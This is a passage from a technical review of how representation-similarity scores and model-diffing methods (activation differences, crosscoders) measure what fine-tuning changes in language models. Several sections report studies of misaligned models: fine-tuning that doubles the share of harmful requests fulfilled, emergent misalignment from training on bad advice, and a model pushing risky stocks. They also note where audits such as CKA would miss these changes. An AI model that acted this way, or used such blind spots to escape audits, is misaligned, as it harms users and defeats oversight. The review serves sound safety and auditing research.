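These experiments mostly compare kinds of map, so they offer little evidence on whether CKA, mKNN or Procrustes distance can predict how well tools will move between two models. The closest tests involve languages within one model. In *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026), a study of African languages, CKA significantly predicted transfer (how well training in one language helped in another) in only two of nine conditions. The correlation between similarity and transfer was between 0.37 and 0.60 within models, but -0.18 when results from different models were pooled. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) is more encouraging, since its steering vector worked better between languages with closer representations.

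Low similarity doesn't reliably indicate useful differences either. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) used CKA to encourage diversity among the members of an ensemble, a group of models that work together. On images, this ensemble outperformed one whose models differed only by chance, but none of the many variants tested in language modelling did.

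A small labelled test on the new model is a safer guide than any of these scores. Alpman and Altun found that a moved probe matched a new one trained on at most four labelled examples for unsafe prompts, about 20 for truthfulness and 57 for mathematics. A developer with a few dozen labels could therefore use them to check a moved probe, or to train a new one that may work just as well.

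## Measuring how much fine-tuning changed a model

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the two models usually share coordinates. For example, dimension 700 of the residual stream usually plays roughly the same role in both models. CKA ignores rotations because separately trained networks have no common coordinates. We don't need to ignore rotations when we compare a model with its own fine-tuned copy, and doing so can hide changes that comparing matched activations directly would show.

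### Why the coordinates usually survive

Small updates are often enough to adapt a model. In *SliceFine*, Kowsher, Polat and colleagues (2026) trained only a few rows or columns of each weight matrix at a time and froze the rest. Their models performed about as well as models adapted with standard lightweight methods. The frozen weights were trained in the base model's coordinates, so rotating the residual stream would disrupt them.

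Full fine-tuning could in principle rotate the residual stream and counter-rotate every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, but the gradient has no component in that direction because the change leaves the outputs and the training loss the same. This argument is theoretical, and practical optimisers do not follow the gradient exactly.

Some indirect evidence suggests that fine-tuned models keep their base model's coordinates, at least in the early layers. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared pairs of models fine-tuned from the same base, one on clean data and one on corrupted data. In the early layers, the centred cosine between matched activations was generally very high, whereas it would be near 0 for separately trained models. Tsatsos's finding that an old safety probe still worked after further training also supports this.

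Zu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping Representation Similarity in Finetuning for Medical Image Analysis*, fine-tuned an image model on five medical datasets. They penalized changes to its features but deliberately allowed any rotation. A rotation does no harm on the new task, because that task's classifier trains at the same time. But they wanted to keep the model useful for other tasks, and a classifier already trained on the base features would fail after a large rotation unless someone rotated it too.

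The penalty is also looser than CKA because it compares only the covariance matrices of the features, up to a rotation. These matrices match whenever the principal components have the same variances, even if the images have swapped positions in feature space. The penalty still raised the average CKA with the base model from 0.52 to 0.68, while average performance fell only from 72.0 to 71.0.

### Six changes and four scores

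Suppose a layer has 12 dimensions, and we record its activations for 10,000 inputs. The first dimension is always 10 or -10, the next ten are 1 or -1, all with random signs, and the last is always 0. Every activation then has length √110 (about 10.5). The table shows four scores for each of six possible effects of fine-tuning. Relative distance is ‖Y - X‖ / ‖X‖, without any alignment. We calculated these figures from the formulas rather than measuring them in trained models.

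| Change | CKA | Raw cosine | Centred cosine | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every input turns by 90 degrees | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Every activation doubles | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Every input shifts by 10 in the unused dimension | 1 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.95 |
| New random signs replace the ten small dimensions | 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| 1% of inputs shift by 10 in the unused dimension | 1.00 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.10 |
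| 1% of inputs shift by 1,000 in the unused dimension | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 9.5 |

CKA is close to 1 in the first five rows, although the rotation would break a probe trained on the original model and the fourth change destroys ten of the eleven dimensions in use. Relative distance detects the change in every row, but one number can't show which kind of change it was.

In the last two rows, the activations of the same 100 inputs are shifted. A shift of about the activations' own length barely affects CKA, while one a hundred times larger reduces it to almost zero. The larger shift also lowers the centred cosine of inputs that did not move, because it changes the average activation by 10 and centring subtracts that change from their activations too.

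The list of how far each input moved is more informative than any of these averages. In the last two rows, it contains 9,900 zeros and 100 large numbers, which shows that the change is confined to a few inputs. We can compute this list only if the representations before and after fine-tuning share coordinates.

### Layers that change and layers that matter

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) asked whether a task depends most on the layers that fine-tuning changes most. They fine-tuned all the weights of four models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters on six datasets for sentiment, question answering and English-to-French translation. To measure change, they compared attention patterns before and after training, decoded each layer's activations through the model's output layer, and computed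 CKA at every layer.

Li and colleagues measured importance with edge attribution patching, which estimates how much performance would drop if one connection inside the fine-tuned model carried activations from a prompt with its key words masked. The 400 most important connections were concentrated in a few layers, which were not necessarily the layers whose attention patterns had changed most. They describe the correlation between change and importance as weak, but give no coefficient. CKA showed the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

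They interpret a CKA of 1 as an unchanged representation, which the first three rows of the table contradict. They compute CKA with every token as a row, and their description doesn't mention centring or dominant dimensions. This could matter for Llama 2 7B, one of the four models, because a few of its tokens have massive activations in all but the first and last few layers. If fine-tuning doesn't change those tokens, they could keep CKA near 1 through the middle layers, and changes to other tokens would appear only in the last layers. This is a conjecture from the formula. The decoded activations also changed mainly in later layers, so massive activations are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

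The main conclusion doesn't depend on CKA. When Li and colleagues patched corrupted activations into the 400 top-ranked connections, performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections. In another experiment, they trained on one task while freezing the components it shared with a second task. In all nine cases, performance on the second task was better than with ordinary fine-tuning, by 2% to 84%.

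Even with perfect measurements, we might expect only a weak link between how much a part of the model changed and how important it is. Attribution patching finds what the fine-tuned model uses, including parts that the base model already used and fine-tuning did not change. A more direct test would replace the activations in one layer of the fine-tuned model with the base model's and measure how much of the new skill disappears. This swap is possible because the two models share coordinates.

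### Harmful prompts and harmless prompts

Fine-tuning on harmless reasoning examples can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*. The share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The effect did not appear in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, in two models from other developers, or with a different mathematics dataset.

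To find the layers responsible, Zhu and colleagues compared each model with its base version on 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. They centred the activations, took only the last token of each prompt, and computed a ratio for every layer:

```
ratio = (1 - CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 - CKA on harmless prompts)
```

In layer 23 of the smaller model, CKA was 0.819 on harmful prompts and 0.920 on harmless ones, so it was 2.27 times as far below 1 on harmful prompts. This ratio was at least 1.45 throughout layers 20 to 26. In the larger model, it peaked at 1.50 in layer 17 and was below 1 from layer 21 onwards. Zhu and colleagues take a ratio above 1 to mean that the change is specific to safety.

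A ratio controls for change that affects all prompts, but only if the activations are equally spread out on both sets of prompts. Suppose a layer has one component, with variance 4 on harmless prompts and 2 on harmful ones, and fine-tuning adds an unrelated component of variance 1 to both. CKA falls to 0.970 on the harmless prompts and 0.894 on the harmful ones. The ratio of the two drops is 3.5, although training did the same thing to both sets. Whether this happened in the Qwen models is untested. Comparing how far matched activations moved would avoid the problem.

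The ratio is also unstable when both changes are tiny. In layer 6 of the smaller model it was 2.21, almost as high as the peak, even though CKA was 0.976 on harmful prompts and 0.989 on harmless ones. Zhu and colleagues dismiss the early layers as noise for this reason. They whitened the data when comparing directions for reasoning and safety, but not when computing CKA, so a dominant component could still determine the ratio.

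Their stronger evidence comes from an intervention that relies on shared coordinates. For each layer, they found the direction in the base model that separates refusing from complying, and measured how far fine-tuning moved each activation along it. They then repeated the training with a penalty on this movement. Applying the penalty to layers 15 to 19 of the larger model reduced the share of harmful requests it fulfilled from 25.3% to 11.3%, slightly below the base model's level.

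For the smaller model, the peak in the CKA ratio was a poor guide to where the penalty had to act. Penalising layers 20 to 26, where the ratio peaked, lowered the share only from 20.3% to 18.7%. It returned to the base model's 10.0% after Zhu and colleagues extended the penalty to layers 19 to 32. Before any penalty, the average size of the movement along the safety direction was 0.47 in layers 20 to 26 and 5.68 in later layers, though activations are also larger there.

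Zhu and colleagues also correlated each harmful prompt's movement with the change in how harmful the response was, and found correlations of 0.475 for the smaller model and 0.277 for the larger one. These figures cover only the prompts whose harmfulness score changed, about a third of them. The positive sign is also puzzling, because they count movement towards refusal as positive. It supports their reading only if they subtracted the fine-tuned model's score from the base model's. The penalty experiment is better evidence that this movement contributes to the harm.

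### Clean and noisy training data

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* examines how errors in training data change a model's internal activations, using GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment, question answering and translation. The corrupted datasets had wrong labels, typing errors or grammatical errors in 20%, 30% or 40% of examples. At each layer, the study compared the model fine-tuned on clean data with the one fine-tuned on corrupted data, using the centred cosine of matched inputs and linear CKA. The scores therefore measure the effect of the corruption, not how far either model moved from its base.

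Wrong labels lowered accuracy the most. When 40% of the labels were wrong, Qwen2's sentiment accuracy fell from 94.4% to 57.7% and GPT-2's from 91.3% to 75.5%. Wrong labels also produced the lowest similarity scores, mostly in later layers. Cosine and CKA showed the same general pattern. If training on wrong labels had only rotated the activations, cosine would have fallen while CKA stayed near 1.

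The paper calls a low CKA "definitive evidence" that the relations between inputs have fundamentally changed. A low score proves that the centred Gram matrices differ, but a few inputs can cause the difference, as in the last row of the earlier table. The paper centres activations to correct for vectors that all point in similar directions, but Timkey and van Schijndel found that centring alone is not always enough. The paper also doesn't state which token each activation came from, so we can't tell whether extreme first tokens affected the scores.

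Its most useful addition is a baseline from models trained on clean data with different random seeds. These had a CKA of at least 0.890 with one another, compared with 0.11 to 0.42 under noise, so ordinary variation between clean runs can't explain the low scores. But noisy runs vary much more. With 40% wrong labels, three further seeds gave Llama-2 sentiment accuracies of 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. A second baseline comparing noisy runs with one another would show how much of the drop in CKA is a consistent effect of the noise.

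### Forgetting after reinforcement learning

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared two ways of teaching a model a new task. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce given answers, while reinforcement learning rewards the model's own successful attempts. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. When both methods performed similarly on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities.

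Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the language models' activations with those of the base model on random Wikipedia paragraphs, a sensible choice for measuring side effects because the text is unrelated to the training tasks. They chose models with similar accuracy on the new task and used CKNNA, the version of CKA restricted to near neighbours. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. The CKNNA formula centres the Gram matrices, but the paper doesn't report which tokens they pooled or how they handled dominant dimensions.

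Another weakness of the printed formula is that both its numerator and its denominator include only pairs of paragraphs that are neighbours in both models. If the code follows the formula, neighbours that fine-tuning separated are left out of the calculation. The score could then stay high even if most neighbour relations had changed, so 0.94 is weaker evidence of preservation than it appears.

The claim about forgetting is based on six benchmarks of earlier abilities, not on this score. To explain the difference, Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under both training methods. In hundreds of small experiments, they took a network that had learned to classify digits and clothing and trained it further on digits alone. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each quantity explained.

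| Quantity | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the base model's outputs, on the new task | 96% |
| Distance that activations moved | 52–55% |
| Size of the weight change, by three measures | 34–58% |

The distance that activations moved predicted forgetting poorly because the relationship between the two differed across training methods. This is the most direct test in the four studies of whether the amount of internal change predicts a loss of ability. It used plain distances in a three-layer network, so it doesn't show how well CKA would predict forgetting in a language model. In the language models, KL divergence still explained 71% of the variation.

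Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the explanation by training the small network with supervised fine-tuning on answers chosen to stay as close as possible to the base model's outputs. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Neither this result nor the benchmark comparison depends on a representation score.

### What a low CKA shows

The four studies computed their scores in different ways and relied on them to different degrees.

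| Study | Centring | Rows compared | Dominant dimensions | Evidence beyond the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Not stated | Every token, on six task datasets | Not addressed | Patching and freezing |
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes | Last token of 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts | Not removed for CKA | Behaviour, probes and a training penalty |
| *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* | Yes | Test examples for each task, token not stated | Not removed | Accuracy, probes and a seed baseline |
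| Shenfeld and colleagues | Yes, in the formula | Wikipedia paragraphs, token not stated | Not addressed | Benchmarks, output divergence and altered training answers |

When the base and fine-tuned models are run on the same inputs, a low CKA at a layer shows that fine-tuning changed that layer's activations. If the activations were the same, CKA would be 1, apart from rounding errors. The score doesn't show how many inputs the change affected or whether it matters.

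In the noise study, CKA was low even for examples where the corrupted data left the model's prediction unchanged. When Qwen2 was trained on sentiment data with 40% wrong labels, last-layer CKA was 0.612 for these examples and 0.260 for those whose predictions changed, both well below the seed baseline of 0.890. For Llama-2 on question answering, CKA was slightly higher for the examples whose predictions changed.

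In the last layer of Zhu and colleagues' smaller model, CKA with the base model was only 0.47 on harmless prompts, but the model's score on graduate-level science questions barely changed, from 29.7% to 28.6%. One possible reason is that training taught the model a new response format. After training, it began 46% of its responses to harmful requests with an explicit thinking section, which the base model never did. The final layer's activations at the last token of the prompt are used to predict the first word of the response, so a new opening could change them greatly without any loss of knowledge.

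A low CKA also does not show that fine-tuning erased what the base model had learned. Zu and colleagues trained a network from scratch on each medical dataset and compared it with the pretrained model. By CKA, this network was closer to the pretrained model than the fully fine-tuned one was, scoring 0.36 compared with 0.32 on skin lesions and 0.67 compared with 0.58 on colon images. Yet fine-tuning gave far better accuracy on skin lesions, at 84.6% compared with 66.9%, so the pretrained weights had clearly helped.

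### What a high CKA shows

The opposite inference, that a high CKA means little changed, is much weaker. Zhu and colleagues' results show how the choice of prompts can mislead an auditor. On harmless prompts, layer 23 of the smaller model has a CKA of 0.92, although the model fulfils twice as many harmful requests after fine-tuning. Layer 20 has a CKA of 0.92 even on the harmful prompts.

Changes in low-variance directions are also easy to miss, as the BERT deletion test showed. In the 12-dimensional example, replacing one of the ten small dimensions with random signs leaves CKA at 0.9999, but a safety probe that reads that dimension would then perform at chance. None of the four studies made a small, known change of this kind to test whether the score would detect it.

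Plain distance limits how much a linear probe's output can change after fine-tuning. Let δ be the relative distance and s the average squared length of the base activations. For any linear probe with weights of length 1, the average squared change in its output is at most δ²s. If δ is 0, every probe gives the same output as before on those inputs, whereas probe outputs can still change when CKA is 1.

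The guarantee may still be too loose when δ is small but not zero. Replacing one small dimension in the example gives a δ of only 0.13, because most of each activation's length lies in the large dimension. With shared coordinates, we can correct for this by dividing the movement along each direction by the base model's standard deviation along that direction. The typical movement is then 1.41 standard deviations along the replaced dimension and 0 along the others.

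This correction exaggerates noise in directions that the base model hardly uses, so it requires comparing fine-tuning runs with different seeds. It also makes a shift into an unused direction stand out, even if the shift is small and affects only 1% of inputs.

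## Model diffing: finding what training changed

A model and its fine-tuned copy can have a CKA of 0.93 whether the copy learned a new writing style or learned to recommend reckless investments. Model diffing tries to find what the copy learned. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare it to version control software, which shows programmers which lines of a program changed so that they don't have to reread all of it. They mainly want to find behaviour that nobody thought to test for. They suggest, for example, that diffing could have caught the excessive flattery in an April 2025 update of GPT-4o before its release.

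### The average difference on unrelated text

The simplest diff subtracts one model's activations from the other's, which makes sense when the two share coordinates. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) does this for 33 models fine-tuned on narrow datasets. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned a word-guessing game with a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. The other six showed *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on bad advice about one subject starts giving harmful answers about many others.

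They ran each model and its original on 10,000 passages of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they took the activations for each of the first five tokens and computed

```
average difference at position j = average over passages of (fine-tuned activation - original activation)
```

This average tends to cancel out changes that depend on a passage's content, leaving the changes that fine-tuning makes regardless of the text.

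Two methods turn the resulting vectors into words. The logit lens feeds a vector straight into the model's output layer and lists the tokens that score highest. Patchscope inserts the vector into the model while it processes a prompt of repeated words, then records what the model predicts next. Patchscope worked better. At the most informative of the five positions, 20% to 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning subject, as judged by another language model.

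Adding the vector to the model's activations as it generates text exaggerates what the model learned. When Minder and colleagues did this to a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it promoted high-growth stocks instead.

To measure how useful these clues are, the researchers gave them to a GPT-5 agent that had to work out what each model had learned. Another model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5. An answer generally had to identify only the broad subject to get a 2, but needed specific details for a higher grade.

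| What the investigator could use | Grade of 2 or higher | Grade of 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions to the models, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

The differences were therefore worth far more than extra questions, though the investigator usually found the subject and not the details.

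In practice, an auditor might not have the exact model that a developer started from. For ten of the false-fact models, Minder and colleagues therefore subtracted the activations of the pretrained model, which had no chat training. The difference now included the effects of chat training as well as the false facts. The traces were weaker, but the investigator did about as well as before.

### What centring throws away

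If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every passage's activation at some position, centring removes that vector, and CKA stays at 1 however long it is. An auditor who computed only CKA would miss the vector that the investigator used to identify the subject of the fine-tuning.

Real differences vary somewhat between passages. Each is the average difference plus a remainder, and centring removes only the average. The remainders could still lower CKA, but the drop would not depend on the average difference.

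The result also depends on which tokens become rows of the matrix. Minder and colleagues found that later positions generally carry less information about the fine-tuning. As an extreme case, suppose fine-tuning shifts the activations of only the first five tokens in each 100-token passage. If every token becomes a row, this is a subset shift affecting 5% of the rows, so centring can't undo it. In the 12-dimensional layer from the previous section, a shift of 10 (about the length of an activation) in the unused dimension would lower CKA only to 0.999, while a shift of 100 would lower it to 0.21. The drop could be smaller in a real transformer, because first tokens often have massive activations that already lie far from the rest.

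These figures follow from the formulas. A direct test would compute CKA on the same fine-tuned models, both at single positions and with all tokens pooled. Whatever the result, reporting the average difference alongside any centred score would take almost no extra work.

### Traces that are too easy to read

Minder and colleagues warn that their test models are probably unrealistic. Each model is trained only on examples about one subject, so it can reduce its training error by always leaning towards that subject. They consider this a form of overfitting.

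To test the idea, they replaced the part of each activation along the average difference with the original model's value. Three fine-tuned models then predicted their own training data less accurately, as expected if the constant shift helped there. The Qwen and Llama models predicted ordinary text more accurately. Gemma did slightly worse on ordinary text, but by about as much as it did with unrelated difference vectors.

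Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces considerably, even at one unrelated example for every ten on the subject. With equal amounts of each, the investigator no longer averaged a grade above 2 in any setting. But the Llama model also learned the false facts less well, so its weaker traces may partly reflect weaker learning. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace, so an empty result from this method doesn't show that training changed nothing.

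Comparing the models' outputs may work better for diluted training. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) also runs both models on general text, but compares the scores they give each possible next token. It lists the tokens whose scores rose most at each position, then finds the tokens that appear on the most lists. This found more relevant tokens than activation differences did at every mixture tested, including one with two unrelated examples for each relevant one, and it helped the investigator more. The method needs no access to activations, so the invariances of activation scores don't affect it, but it can't detect an internal change that leaves the outputs unchanged.

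Other researchers train a language model to describe activation differences in plain sentences. The model in *Activation Oracles* (2025) identified that another model had learned risky financial advice, using only the difference in activations on a harmless prompt. Such descriptions need to be compared with those for other fine-tuned models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), words such as "book" and "song" appeared regardless of what the fine-tuning had taught. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers and found that two apparent detections of hidden behaviour were false.

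### Crosscoders

An average difference can blend several changes into one vector. Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, try to separate them. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns a single dictionary of features from two models at once. For each input, it decides how strongly every feature is active, and it uses the same strengths to rebuild both models' activations:

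```
base activation ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + ... + base bias
chat activation ≈ f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + ... + chat bias
```

Here fⱼ is the strength of feature j, and most strengths are 0 on any given input. The vectors bⱼ and cⱼ are the feature's directions in the base model and the chat model. If a feature matters only to the chat model, bⱼ should shrink to nothing, because it doesn't help to rebuild the base model's activations. This suggests a simple label, the relative norm:

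```
relative norm = ½ · (1 + (‖cⱼ‖ - ‖bⱼ‖) / max(‖cⱼ‖, ‖bⱼ‖))
```

This measure is 1 if only the chat direction exists, 0 if only the base direction exists, and 0.5 if the two are equally long. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) count a feature as chat-only at 0.9 or above, shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only at 0.1 or below.

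If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation, the chat model's bias can absorb it, and no feature needs to represent the change. An auditor who looks only at the features would miss it, and CKA would not detect it either. Comparing the two models' biases would reveal it.

The relative norm also depends on the scale of the activations, which CKA ignores. If fine-tuning doubled every activation and changed nothing else, each chat direction would be twice as long as its base direction, so every feature would have a relative norm of 0.75 and none would count as shared. Minder and colleagues saw a milder shift in Gemma 2 2B, where the chat model's larger activations moved the whole distribution of relative norms upwards. Scaling both models' activations to the same average length beforehand would correct for an overall difference in size.

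### False "new" features

A crosscoder can also label a feature as new when both models have it. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this happens. Both come from the original training penalty, which adds fⱼ(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖) for every active feature to limit how many are active at once.

They call the first *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a feature contributes 1 unit to the base model's activations and 3 units to the chat model's, and that the crosscoder minimises squared error plus twice the length of each direction. For a base-model direction of length b, the loss is (1 - b)² + 2b = 1 + b², which is lowest at b = 0. For a chat-model direction of length c, the loss is (3 - c)² + 2c, which is lowest at c = 2. The relative norm should be 0.83 but comes out at 1, so a feature that is only weaker in the base model looks absent there.

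In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder splits a concept shared by both models into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature. If every direction has length 1, these two features have a total penalty of f + f, the same as the f(1 + 1) penalty for one shared feature with two directions. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one from each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

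To detect these errors, they calculated how much to scale each chat-only feature's chat direction to best explain the base model's activations, then divided that by the corresponding amount for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. Repeating the calculation on the crosscoder's base reconstruction and on what it failed to reconstruct shows which of the two errors occurred. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features in Gemma failed this check.

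The repair replaces the penalty with BatchTopK, which allows a fixed number of active features per input on average. Training no longer penalizes length, so weak directions can remain. Splitting a shared concept into two features now uses two of the allowed active features instead of one, which discourages splitting. Most chat-only features in the repaired crosscoder passed the check.

A causal test confirmed that the new labels better identify the important features. Minder and colleagues added features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how close the output came to the chat model's. They ranked the same number of features from the repaired crosscoder by relative norm and compared the two halves. Near the start of a response, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap, while adding the bottom half closed only 6%. With the original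 crosscoder, ranking by relative norm did not identify the important features.

Over full responses, the part of the chat activations that the repaired crosscoder still failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the chat model's behaviour as the part it captured. The crosscoder also cannot distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old concept that now responds to different inputs, so labelling a concept "chat-only" does not show that the model learned it during chat training.

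Methods that avoid false alarms may also miss real changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several kinds of crosscoder on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. BatchTopK crosscoders found the relevant feature in some of them, and a version that reserves features for what the original and fine-tuned models share found it in six. The paper's own version, which reserves features for what the two models don't share and trains those features on activation differences, found it in all ten.

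Jiralerspong and Bricken also reserve some features for each model by fixing those features' directions in the other model at zero. In simulations where they knew which concepts were exclusive to one model, this recovered more of those concepts but usually produced more false ones. They consider this worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than checking a spurious one. Comparing Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, they found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening either feature changed the model's answers accordingly.

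However, the labels are less clear when the models were trained separately. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary language model with one that activates only some of its parts for each token. The relative norms did not fall into three clear groups, so the number of "exclusive" features depended heavily on the cutoff the researchers chose.

### A shared direction for misalignment

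Model diffing has also produced a claim that models converge. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues argued that models with emergent misalignment share a direction in activation space, even if they learned from different kinds of harmful advice. Nadaf (2026) recounts their figures in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Each model's direction was the difference between its average activations and those of the model it came from. The cosine between any two models' directions was above 0.8 in all but four layers, whereas random directions in a space of the same dimension typically have cosines of about 0.014 in absolute value.

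All the models were fine-tuned copies of one released model, so a raw cosine makes sense. Soligo and colleagues also tested what the direction does by removing it from one model's activations. Removing it at every layer cut the share of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and removing it at a single layer cut the share to 4%. Removing the same direction from two other models, trained on different data and in different ways, eliminated 90% and 78% of their misaligned answers. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding such a direction can also induce misalignment.

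The cosine alone could not have established this. An average difference contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including subject and style. Suppose two models each move 3 units towards "gives advice" and 1 unit in their own separate harmful directions. Their changes are (3,1,0) and (3,0,1), and the cosine is 0.9, although the harmful directions are orthogonal. Now suppose each moves 1 unit in a shared harmful direction and 3 units towards its own format. The changes are (1,3,0) and (1,0,3), and the cosine is only 0.1.

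Li and colleagues found that the format of the training data matters a great deal. They compared Olmo and Qwen models with about 32 billion parameters, trained on datasets that all cause some emergent misalignment. They sometimes rewrote the advice in these datasets as computer code without changing its content.

| Model | Datasets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
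| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | -0.04 |
| Olmo | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes in art | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | -0.12 |

The change from training on medical advice was closer to the one from training on opinions about art than to the one from training on the same medical advice written as code. The models could still have a harmful direction in common, as the second toy example shows. Training in code format also caused about half as much misalignment on average, so a shared harmful part would make up less of the total change. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared the three strongest components of the change instead of a single average. The second component for insecure code closely matched the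 first for toxic text, as we would expect if the models shared a direction that isn't always the strongest.

### Cosines and interventions

Li and colleagues' stronger challenge comes from an intervention on an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. They don't report the effect of removing a random direction alongside these figures, so the increase may partly reflect general disruption. Even so, the insecure-code direction clearly cannot substitute for the medical one.

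Random directions decided the matter in an experiment by Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, who trained four small models from different developers on insecure code. Subtracting a model's own direction reduced the number of answers with unrequested code by 21 to 51 out of 115. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect in three of the models, and the result for Gemma was borderline. Syed then used linear maps to carry directions from one developer's model to another's. Six of the 12 transfers also reduced unrequested code, by 13 to 46 answers, but random directions or directions at right angles did about as well. Without that control, the transfers would have looked like evidence for a harmful direction common to all four. (The test counted stray code, which is only a rough sign of misalignment.)

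Another of Syed's controls, a model trained on secure code, is less convincing. Its effect size along its own average difference was 0.0. Any measurable shift would make this number positive, because the dot product of a nonzero vector with itself is positive. The control's activations apparently didn't change at all, which is surprising after training and may point to a fault.

The case for a shared mechanism is stronger among copies of one model trained on harmful advice. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. They ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one pushed the original model's activations in the misaligned direction, and the same three heads ranked in the top five in all three copies. When they replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads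 with those from the original model, misaligned answers fell far more than when they replaced the outputs of random heads from the same layers.

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These rates come from only nine prompts, with 16 answers each. Haseeb and Tahir also swapped the outputs of the three common heads between copies. On average, the swapped-in outputs had 59% to 119% as much effect on a copy's preference for harmful answers as the copy's own outputs did.

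Nadaf looked for the structure before any harmful training, by having Qwen2.5-14B read identical answers twice, once with an instruction that presented the speaker as reckless and once with one that presented the speaker as cautious, and extracting a few directions from the difference. Removing these directions throughout training on harmful advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random ones left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the extracted directions to the untouched model raised its rate from 0% to as much as 45.4%.

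That is strong evidence that these directions can cause misalignment. But the model trained without them also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data, so removing them may have left it unable to play a reckless character at all. When Nadaf removed the directions only after training, misalignment fell by just 36%.

The evidence for a shared direction comes from the interventions, which support it for copies of one model trained on similar advice. The high cosines are consistent with a shared direction but could largely reflect format. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misaligned models had seemed to recover after a handful of good examples, but most of the effect disappeared once the researchers evened out response lengths. Response length could similarly affect an average difference.

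An auditor who monitors for the direction from advice-trained models might miss a model that became misaligned by learning to write insecure code. A low cosine similarity with that direction would therefore not show that a new model is safe.
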